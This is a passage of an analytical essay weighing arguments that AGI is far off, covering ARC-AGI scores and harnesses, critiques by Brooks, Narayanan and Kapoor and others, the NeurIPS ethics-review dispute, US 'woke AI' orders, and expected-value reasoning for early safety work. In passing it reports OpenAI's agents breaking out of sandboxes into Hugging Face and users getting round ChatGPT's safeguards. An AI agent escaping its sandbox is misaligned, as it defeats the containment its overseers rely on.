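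Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's result, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward. This greatly weakens any argument that still cites his tests as evidence that AGI is far off.

How much credit the models deserve is disputed. All the scores above from September onwards come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Between moves, this harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With a different harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the other, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. In *Astra's AGI score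 came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the software for Astra's near-perfect score.

That goes too far. ARC Prize describes the second harness as letting a model reuse its earlier work, which is different from telling it how to play. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But the gap makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

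Zeng and colleagues found an even larger effect with a harness called Schema. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it, though the team reran the games with weaker scores using more computing effort and kept the better score. They didn't change the model, so its score without Schema greatly understated what it could do. The result covers only public games, and ARC Prize has not verified it.

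Small teams have also made rapid progress in a contest where systems run on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a freely available language model. It scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. When it plays a game, it tests guesses with short runs of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so anything it learned about them came from playing and taking notes.

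Chollet's supporters can still make two good points. First, people designed the note-taking, the tests and the training, and Frieder credits the result to many such choices, so some of the intelligence may belong to the engineers. Second, the score counts only actions. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, and the model had already trained on more text than any person could read. Whether it learned "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether one counts actions, money or training text.

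Marcus adds that success on ARC does not prove AGI, and that he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation says its tests exist to measure whatever gap remains, so it would be unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts. But critics will need a new example to replace the one they had in 2025, when they could point to something that people found easy and the best models could barely do.

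### From demonstration to everyday use

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that AGI is near because machines take so long to get out of the laboratory. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year until 2050.

Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not be demonstrated in a laboratory before 2026. He gave 2030 as the earliest year for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. He thought a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048, and he didn't expect to live to see one that understood people as a six-year-old does.

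Self-driving cars are his favourite precedent. The engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, but more than thirty years passed before companies were selling driverless rides in American cities. A demonstration has to work only once, on a road the engineers have chosen. A taxi has to handle rare cases, such as a burst water main or a policeman waving it the wrong way down a one-way street, and each of these can take years to find and fix.

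In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Brooks explained why demonstrations mislead people. Someone who can tell that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether you can eat one. The programs of 2017 could label the photo correctly but couldn't answer such questions, and people who saw the correct label assumed that they could.

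Brooks applied similar reasoning to human-shaped robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Several companies hoped to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. Brooks objected that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that video records none of what they detect, so a robot could not learn how hard to press a match just by watching people light one.

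This is a strong argument about robots, but it supports a late date for AGI only if AGI needs a body, and many definitions deliberately don't require one. Software also spreads much faster than machinery, because a company can give an improved language model to every customer within a day, while a robot maker has to build and deliver each new arm. Current language models can also answer the questions about the Frisbee, so the gap between performance and competence has narrowed at least in the example Brooks chose.

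His forecasting record also needs careful interpretation. Many of his predictions are only that something will not happen before a given date, so they fail only if progress is faster than he expected. A good score shows that other people were too optimistic about cars and robots, but it is much weaker evidence about software that does research.

### The missing roadmap

In November 2026 the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and four co-authors made a broader argument, which doesn't depend on any particular weakness of current models. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026), they argue that nobody has a roadmap to AGI, because nobody knows how to build it: "If they did, they would have done so already." They think AI companies are therefore counting on AI systems to work out how to build it.

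Hattiangadi and colleagues argue mainly against a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who predict fully automated AI research by 2028 and a rapid intelligence explosion after that. Hattiangadi's group replies that progress depends on many things at once, including model designs, hardware, data and training environments, and that any of these could become a bottleneck. Progress might also require a conceptual advance, such as a discovery in cognitive science that nobody has made yet. They say the ability to write and debug code is "hardly sufficient" to get past these obstacles. If people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, Hattiangadi's group sees no reason to think that the machines people build will know.

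The point about bottlenecks is the best part of the argument. If AI did 90% of the work of AI research a hundred times faster, but the other 10%, such as waiting for new chips, took as long as before, the whole process would go only about nine times faster. That would still fit a decade of progress into about thirteen months, so a bottleneck has to be severe to rule out a sharp acceleration.

The lack of a roadmap is a weaker reason to think AGI is far off. Engineers often know how to build something years before they have the money or equipment, so the fact that nobody has built AGI doesn't prove that nobody knows how. People have also built things without understanding in advance how they would work. The researchers who trained the first large language models had no plan for adding translation, then programming, then mathematics. They made the models larger, trained them on more text and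 found out afterwards what they could do.

People also don't need to understand a skill fully to build a machine that exceeds them at it. The best chess programs, for example, would easily beat their own programmers. But AGI is a much harder target than chess, and success at one game doesn't show that the same approach will work for everything.

The paper's conclusion is also much stronger than its premises. It says at one point that the missing details make claims of imminent AGI "highly uncertain", but later that any rational estimate of the probability of catastrophe should be "vanishingly slim". As with the breakthrough that Ng said nobody could predict, an unknown route to AGI may turn out to be short. Justifying a tiny probability would require evidence that the obstacles are large, which a list of possible obstacles doesn't provide.

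### Capability, products and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's large social effects to take decades, and their argument could hold even if AI methods keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. They expect each to move at its own speed.

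A better model does little to speed up most of the work of putting it into use. A laboratory may need only a year to develop a model that can find tumours in scans. A company then has to turn the model into a product that works with a hospital's record system and satisfies regulators. Hospitals have to buy it, train their staff and decide who is responsible when it misses a tumour.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their main historical example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained very little at first. The big gains came decades later, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet in this way, not that it is unimportant.

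LeCun holds a similar view about jobs. In May 2026 he said there was "nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one", according to Fortune (2026). This claim is independent of his argument about world models. Even if language models turned out to be enough for AGI, firms might take a generation to reorganize around them. Language models could also replace a great many office workers even if LeCun is right that they can't reach AGI.

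The argument about slow adoption would not hold if there were a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and a July 2026 keynote on AI as normal technology allowed for one. Chan and colleagues predict this and Hattiangadi and colleagues dismiss it, so the two sides disagree about how likely it is, though they agree that it would matter most.

The usual delays in adopting new technology are also shortest in AI research. A company that trains a better coding model can use it the same afternoon to help build the next one, without needing a regulator's approval or having to persuade customers. Its staff are already experts on the product. If slow adoption is the main limit on AI's effects, that limit is weakest in AI research, where a sharp acceleration would begin.

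Harm can also spread faster than benefits. A hospital may take ten years to adopt AI for its own work, but a criminal can use AI to break into its computers in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools, for example to find security flaws before criminals do. That is true of hospitals with a good security team and the money to replace old equipment, but many have neither.

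### Which safety work the sceptics would accept

It doesn't follow from any of these arguments that all safety work is a waste of time, and most people who make them don't say that it is. LeCun comes closest to saying so. He told Forlini in October 2026 that people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers in AI companies suffered from paranoia.

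He is much less hostile to safety research when he discusses specific failures. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes that were supposed to contain them, and he called such incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul he said that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that building AI under proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. Designing better sandboxes, training models to refuse and writing safety standards are all forms of safety research.

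LeCun has even done some safety work in advance. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 plan for machines with world models, includes a fixed module that scores predicted outcomes and steers the machine away from bad ones. He later described such built-in limits as guardrails. This is a proposal for making a design safe before anyone has built it, which critics of early safety work say can't be done. The proposal is open to Stuart Russell's objection that people can't write down everything they care about. Researchers could work today on testing whether the guardrails would hold.

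Brooks doubts that there will be an emergency. In his 2017 essay he argued that people will meet many moderately intelligent machines long before they meet a dangerous superintelligence, and will adjust both the machines and the world as they go. His argument is compatible with safety work on each generation of machines as it appears, but gives little reason to work on machines that are decades away. Chollet has contributed mostly to measurement. His tests can serve as an early warning, and he has already changed his own forecast in response to one of them.

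Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the fear of an AGI catastrophe and consider the climate effects of the race to build AGI a bigger threat. But they also blame OpenAI for removing safeguards and leaving its models running for weeks with inadequate supervision, which is a complaint about too little safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more safety effort into making society resilient, with better defences in the places that attackers target, and less into keeping powerful models out of people's hands. They argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because the same request for help with an email may come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the model often can't distinguish them.

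Marcus is as skeptical as anyone of the claims made for language models, but he still worries about the risks they pose. He rejected Brockman's suggestion that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. In the same article, he complained that outsiders know too little about how the system works to judge "what new risks we may encounter", and said he doubted the world was ready.

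## The claim that machine learning has drifted toward social justice

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, thinks that activists have pushed machine learning into judging technical work by its politics. He made the case in December 2020, after the 2020 NeurIPS conference introduced two new rules, first on Twitter and then in the Spectator article *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020).

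### Domingos's case

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement of the "potential broader impact" of their work, both good and bad. It also said the organizers could reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The listed grounds included methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias".

Domingos objected that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on "the social goods and evils of this obscure technical advance". Someone who makes an optimization method run 10% faster has no special knowledge of whether it will end up in a hospital scheduling system or a secret police database. Researchers who have to guess anyway will tend to write boilerplate, or whatever they think the reviewers want to read.

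The power to reject papers makes this more serious. People disagree, largely along political lines, about which inequalities are unfair, so reviewers who apply the phrase "unfair bias" have to use their own political judgment. If most of them lean the same way, some papers will face a test that others don't. In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), Domingos called the rules "ideological litmus tests".

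Such a filter could work without rejecting many papers. A paper at NeurIPS can determine whether a doctoral student gets a job, so a student who hears of one rejection may drop a sensitive topic before writing about it. Domingos similarly said that public attacks on well-known researchers frighten junior people most.

### How the rules worked

In 2020 a paper went through these steps.

1. The authors wrote a broader impact statement, which didn't count towards the eight-page limit. If they thought the question didn't apply to their work, they could say so.
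2. Ordinary reviewers judged the paper on its technical merits and could flag it for ethical concerns.
3. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, it went to a separate pool of 22 ethics reviewers, with expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness.
4. The technical reviewers and several levels of conference chairs then discussed the ethics reviews, and the paper was accepted, rejected or accepted on condition that the authors made changes.

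Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words, about one paragraph. Researchers opted out for around 10% of papers, including a quarter of those on theory. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, for OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words. The rule therefore required the least work for theory papers, which Domingos was most worried about, though most theorists still wrote something.

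In a survey for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of the respondents who had submitted a paper believed that reviewers ignored the broader impact statements, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess them.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Since 2021 authors have instead filled in a checklist that covers social effects along with topics such as reproducibility. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found that only 32.9% of accepted papers discussed their social impact in 2021. Most researchers evidently stopped writing about social impact once it was optional, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field had embraced the subject.

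The ethics review has lasted longer, but ethics reviewers now only advise. According to NeurIPS (2026), the main reviewers and chairs are the "sole decision-making process", and in rare situations they may reject a paper for gross violations of the conference's code of ethics. The code is broad. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to consider discrimination, surveillance, weapons, security and the environment, and strongly discourages any work that "could be used to deny people rights to privacy". Read literally, that would cover much ordinary computer vision research.

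### The quarrel that followed

Domingos began by asking on Twitter how the conference would guard against ideological bias in its ethics reviews. GeekWire reported the replies, including one from Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture. She answered that people like Domingos "lack the humility to admit" that they have no skill in qualitative work, which has its own standards of rigour.

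The argument then moved on to other grievances, including the conference's decision to drop the name NIPS, which critics had found offensive, and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, had just left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. Domingos took Google's side and tweeted that she had been "creating a toxic environment" there.

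Domingos's longest exchange was with Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at Nvidia who had led the petition to rename the conference. He says she published a long list of people to "cancel" whose only offence was to follow him or like one of his tweets. Anandkumar later apologized publicly. She also left Twitter, saying she did so for her safety and to reduce her family's anxiety.

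The leaders of the University of Washington's computer science school also issued a statement objecting to Domingos's "Twitter flame war", his use of the word "deranged" and what they saw as his dismissal of concerns about technology that harms marginalized groups. They said that a potential for harm doesn't necessarily make research worthless, but that no one should be excused from considering it. They also asked him to make clear that he spoke only for himself. Domingos called this "cowering before the Twitter mob". One of the signers, Ed Lazowska, told GeekWire that Domingos had the right to tweet and that the school had wanted to distance itself from his views.

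Oren Etzioni, whose survey on superintelligence had annoyed safety researchers four years earlier, agreed with parts of both sides. He thought it was "absolutely essential" to consider the ethics of AI research, but he found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks.

Later that month, researchers including Domingos, Scott Aaronson and Judea Pearl signed *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020), which condemned "repressive actions" in science, such as academic boycotts and attempts to get people fired. In Quillette a few weeks afterwards, Domingos advised readers to use their opponents' tactics against them, and described with approval how investors and customers had pressured an opponent's employer. He anticipated the charge of hypocrisy and replied that his side punishes bullying, while the other side punishes opinions. That distinction is real, but his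 critics would have said that they too were objecting to his conduct.

The episode supports his claim that criticizing the rules could be unpleasant and risky. He says he suffered no formal professional consequences, though a junior researcher without tenure might have fared worse. But the abuse came from people on Twitter, and it doesn't show that the conference's reviewers were rejecting papers for political reasons.

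### Whether an algorithm can be biased

Domingos's Spectator essay opens with decisions made by "algorithms that are mathematically incapable of bias". He compares machine-learning algorithms to the formula y = ax + b, which he says can't be racist or sexist because it contains no information about race or sex.

He concedes in the same essay that data can be biased, which undermines most of the opening claim. A learning algorithm finds a formula, such as ax + b, that fits some data. A bank makes lending decisions with the resulting formula, not the algorithm itself, and the values of a and b depend on the data. The statistician Andrew Gelman made the same reply in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, writing that if x is biased, then ax + b will be biased too.

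Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 200 people (20%) commit one offence in a year. The police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods heavily and record 80% of its offences, but they record only 40% of the second group's. The records will then show 160 offenders in the first group and 80 in the second:

- first group: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16
- second group: 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

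A model that predicts the records perfectly will therefore put the average risk at 16% in one group and 8% in the other, although the two groups offend equally often. A judge who uses the model will think people in the first group are twice as dangerous.

The model made no mathematical error, and it doesn't need data on which group anyone belongs to, because a home address may carry the same information. Checking its accuracy wouldn't expose the problem either, because the engineers would check it against the same police records and find it always right.

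To correct the estimates, we can divide each by the share of offences that the police record, which gives 0.16 / 0.80 = 20% and 0.08 / 0.40 = 20%. But those shares are usually unknown. An analyst who wrongly believed that the police record only 20% of the second group's offences would calculate a risk of 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%, twice that of the first group. Gelman concedes to Domingos that attempts to remove bias aren't automatic and can make things worse, because they add another human judgment that may be biased.

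Domingos's argument is stronger when the records are accurate and the groups really differ. If one group defaults on loans more often, a lender that approves both at the same rate will have to turn down some safer applicants or accept some riskier ones. People disagree about whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, but calling the change "debiasing" hides it.

No correction can satisfy everyone, also for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model labels people as high or low risk, and 60% of those with the high label and 10% of those with the low label go on to offend, whichever group they belong to. The labels mean the same thing for everyone, which sounds fair. But if half of one group offends and a fifth of the other, the model has to give the high label to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Among people who never offend, it will then wrongly label 64% of the first group as high risk,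 but only 10% of the second.

That sounds unfair, but making those error rates equal would mean that the labels no longer meant the same thing in both groups. A model can't meet both standards except in special cases, such as equal rates of offending or perfect prediction. Somebody has to choose between them, and leaving the model alone is one of the choices. The need to choose supports Domingos against anyone who thinks fairness is a purely technical repair, but it weakens his suggestion that an algorithm is neutral until activists tamper with it.

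He also claims that debiasing makes algorithms perform worse, but this is true of only some methods. He mentions Gebru's criticism of commercial face-recognition systems, which made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. A company that fixes this by collecting more varied photographs improves its product.

### How far the field changed

If the ethics review had become an ideological filter, there should be some sign of it in the number of rejections, which the organizers have published.

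| Year | Submissions | Papers sent to ethics review | Reported rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | no figure |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | no figure |

The figures for 2020 come partly from the organizers' report, which is quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science. Only papers with strong technical reviews reached the ethics reviewers that year, so the 13 can't be compared with the hundreds in later years. Seven of the 13 were accepted conditionally, and some of their authors had to discuss risks more clearly or remove a problematic dataset. The four rejections amount to about one in 2,400 submissions, based on the total in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could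 not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, but both the 2020 call for papers and the four reported rejections contradict this.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes a process meant to be "educational, not prohibitive". The conference rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes in time. It also rejected one paper from a separate datasets track, partly for ethical reasons. It conditionally accepted eight more papers, all of which were eventually published.

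In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 500 flagged papers for 2022, slightly more than the 474 that the next year's chairs reported. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged in the main track. In the datasets track, they considered four papers troubling enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to others.

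The 2023 figures are the best evidence for Domingos. According to NeurIPS (2023), the number of main-track papers flagged for discrimination, bias or fairness rose from 47 to 122 in a year. Part of this rise probably came from a change in the form, which in 2023 required reviewers to give a reason for each flag. In 2022 they had flagged 80 papers without giving one. The 122 papers flagged in 2023 were still only 1% of main-track submissions.

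Other conferences flagged a higher share of papers. NAACL (2021), a language-processing conference, sent 143 of its 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to ethics review. The higher rate isn't surprising, since language research often uses people's messages and posts.

Low rejection rates don't fully answer Domingos, since they leave out papers that nobody dared to write. The reviews were also worryingly inconsistent. In a 2021 experiment, the organizers gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. About a quarter of the time, two ethics reviewers who read the same paper disagreed on whether it had an ethical problem. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they didn't like them. This inconsistency gives reviewers room to act on their politics, whether or not they did so. *The Ethics Board* similarly describes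 "a fine line" between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers for their conclusions.

Most of the evidence on research content suggests that the field had drifted very little. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noting which qualities the authors presented as good. They also recorded whether each paper connected its project to a social need and whether it mentioned any possible harm.

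Of the 100 papers, 68 didn't mention a social need. Another 17 mentioned one without justifying the connection, 11 gave some justification and 4 gave a rigorous one. Only two papers mentioned possible harm, one of which discussed it, and none mentioned justice. Nearly all the papers praised technical qualities, with 96% appealing to performance and 89% to generalization (how well a method works on new data).

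Birhane and colleagues, who are critics of the field, interpret these results as a sign that machine learning serves people who already have power. The counts are easier to check than that interpretation, and pairs of annotators agreed fairly well on them. They are also evidence against Domingos's claim, since the most influential work was almost entirely about making algorithms perform better, at least up to 2019. However, the sample ends just before the 2020 rules, so it can't show what changed afterwards, and highly cited papers may differ from typical ones.

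Ashurst and colleagues found that 77 of the papers accepted in 2020, or 4%, were mainly about social aspects of machine learning. That category combined fairness, privacy and AI safety, so fairness papers made up only part of the 4%, though some were probably listed under applications instead.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a more recent count, covers about 6,400 papers on AI ethics and AI safety from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. By comparison, the main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 alone. Even if the search missed half the relevant work, ethics and safety together would be a small part of what the twelve conferences published in those six years. The total doesn't show whether fairness research grew faster than the rest of the field.

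Domingos's claim fits the field's prominent talks better than its papers. Kahn (2020), in *A.I. needs to get real*, reported that the opening keynote at NeurIPS 2020 was about researchers' responsibility for the real-world effects of their work, and that many invited speakers took up the theme. But all three best-paper prizes went to technical research, on GPT-3, game theory and ways of summarizing data, though an audience of more than 20,000 could reasonably conclude from the talks that priorities had changed.

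### Whether social effects are a researcher's job

Defenders of the rules argued that machine learning gets from the laboratory to the public unusually quickly, so its researchers can't leave the consequences to others. Most didn't claim that every paper has interesting social effects. Deborah Raji, who later helped run the ethics review, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that leaving the question to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She said her own education had given her no vocabulary for such questions, which she thought explained some of the alarm. Joe Redmon, who created a widely used system for detecting objects in images, had stopped doing that research because of how others might use it.

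Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, thought that the rule would "lead to trivialization of important issues" and that researchers who specialize in social effects should handle them. People on the left could share this objection, and later evidence gave it some support. Liu and colleagues studied 231 of the statements that authors wrote voluntarily in 2021 and found that only 11% proposed any way of reducing the harms they described. Many authors blamed possible harm on bad data or malicious users, whom they said they could not control.

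Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, see the opposite problem from the one Domingos describes. They argue that mainstream researchers still rarely engage with social questions in depth, but often promise social benefits to win funding and attention. For example, a paper may say that its face-recognition method is convenient and reliable when its only evidence is a benchmark score. They think researchers who make such claims should have to defend them.

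This argument is harder for Domingos to reject than the 2020 rule was, because it is a demand for evidence and he objects to a political test. In its simplest form, it requires nothing further from a researcher who claims only to have made an algorithm 10% faster. Kou and colleagues go further and say that even theoretical work can contain implicit social claims, which revives the earlier dispute.

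### Two communities that shared a word

NeurIPS listed "AI Safety" next to "Fairness and Accountability" in 2020, but mostly different people worked on the two. *Mind the Gap!* mapped who had written papers with whom and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community. Roughly 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The map includes only authors with at least two papers in the collection, about 22% of the total, so it describes regular contributors better than occasional ones.

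Much of the safety community had formed around the fear of losing control of AI. The ethics community studied present harms, and some of its members thought that talk of AGI obscured those harms.

People worried about AGI disagreed about the NeurIPS rules from the start. In a LessWrong discussion, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, one commenter saw "a small win" that might make safety work more acceptable in the field, even if some authors only pretended to care. Another called the policy "wokeness gone wild".

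People worried about an AI catastrophe complained more once companies began releasing chatbots. "Safety" had meant preventing a catastrophe, but companies and journalists now used it to mean stopping a chatbot from insulting people or telling crude jokes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI since the 2000s, and others began calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" to avoid confusion. They feared that a company could advertise its model as safe because it was polite, and that people who disliked the politeness would come to despise all safety research.

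The confusion comes partly from how companies train their models. To make a model polite, they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. They use the same method to make it refuse to explain how to build a weapon. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in December 2022 that OpenAI had tried hard to keep ChatGPT from saying offensive things and that users got round its efforts within days. Someone worried about AGI would care very little about the insults but a great deal that a leading company couldn't make its product behave as intended.

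### From conferences to governments

Governments have since taken up both complaints. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, fraud and the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. This gave researchers who thought "safety" had become too broad some of what they wanted, though "security" suggests hostile people more than a system that escapes control. That June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

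On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate about history and science and admitting uncertainty. The models must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI.

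One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Google's Gemini had produced such pictures in early 2024, after the company tried to make its images of people more varied. This is probably the clearest case of what Domingos had warned about, because an attempt to correct one bias made the system get plain facts wrong.

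A second order, in December 2025, attacked state AI laws with an argument much like Domingos's. It said that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give "false results" to treat groups alike. In the example of the two groups, though, the uncorrected estimates of 16% and 8% are the false ones. Whether a correction makes a model more or less accurate depends on how good the records are, so a general rule can't settle that in advance.

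The order on "woke AI" also raises the question Domingos put to NeurIPS about how to guard against ideological bias in reviewers. Officials must now decide whether a model's answers are neutral, under an order that names one side's ideology as the problem. They have more power than the conference committee did, since a company that fails their test can lose government contracts. Guidance from the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to write the conditions into their purchasing rules.

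The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 likewise ruled out models with ideological "tuning". The next month Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and Anthropic sued. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, restrictions unrelated to race, sex or offensive language.

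## The case for safety work before AGI is near

Stuart Russell expected AGI to take about eighty years, but he still wanted people to prepare for it as they would for an asteroid due in 2069. He makes the same point with a story about aliens in his book *Human Compatible*. In the story, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* describes it, a superior civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply.

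Russell thought the world would start work on the asteroid at once "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed". If astronomers knew that deflecting it would take exactly five years, they could safely wait decades before starting.

The asteroid has a known date, though, and AGI doesn't. Replacing the date with a probability makes it possible to calculate what waiting costs.

### What ten years of waiting costs

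The following numbers only illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast. Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is then 0.98^n, which falls to one half after about 34 years. Suppose also that researchers need 15 years of work to make AGI safe. If they start now, the chance that AGI comes first is:

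1 − 0.98^15 = 26%

If they start in ten years, they will finish in 25 years, and the chance is:

1 − 0.98^25 = 40%

Waiting therefore raises the risk by between 13 and 14 percentage points. The increase would be almost the same if AGI were much nearer. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median at less than seven years, it would come first 79% of the time if researchers started now and 93% of the time if they waited. An early start doesn't help more in that case because a team with so little time would usually finish too late anyway. With Russell's eighty years as the median, the figures are 12% and 19%, so waiting still adds about seven points.

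All this assumes that work done in the first decade is as useful as work done later. Andrew Ng denied this when he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. Suppose only a fifth of the early work carries over, because the rest is about designs that nobody ends up using. Ten years of work then count as two, so the team has 13 years of work left and finishes in year 23. The table uses the 2% chance again.

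| Share of the first decade's work that carries over | Years until the work is finished | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 26% |
| Half | 20 | 33% |
| A fifth | 23 | 37% |
| None (the same as waiting) | 25 | 40% |

If a fifth of the work carries over, a decade of it reduces the risk by only about three percentage points. That would still matter a great deal if the danger is extinction, but it might not be worth the effort if the danger is a series of expensive malfunctions. AGI could also arrive before the safety work is finished and still turn out well.

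A critic could also reject the constant 2%. If AGI were impossible for the next 25 years, a team that started in ten years would still finish just in time. But the critic would have to be nearly certain that AGI won't come early, which takes much more confidence than believing it is probably far off.

The example also assumes that the work must take 15 years. If a larger or better-equipped team could do it in five, waiting would be much safer.

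### Waiting for a signal

In the example, a plan to watch AI closely and start safety work when AGI looks near would fail. After thirty years without AGI, the median date would still be 34 years away, as it would be even on the day before AGI arrived. A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the last one.

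Unlike a die roll, AI research can be observed as it progresses, but Yudkowsky argues that observers won't agree on what they are seeing. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire as smoke began to fill the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. People didn't want to look panicky, so they watched the others, who were also trying to look calm.

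A fire alarm solves this problem, though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. When it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks there will be many signs that AGI is near but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until AGI arrives.

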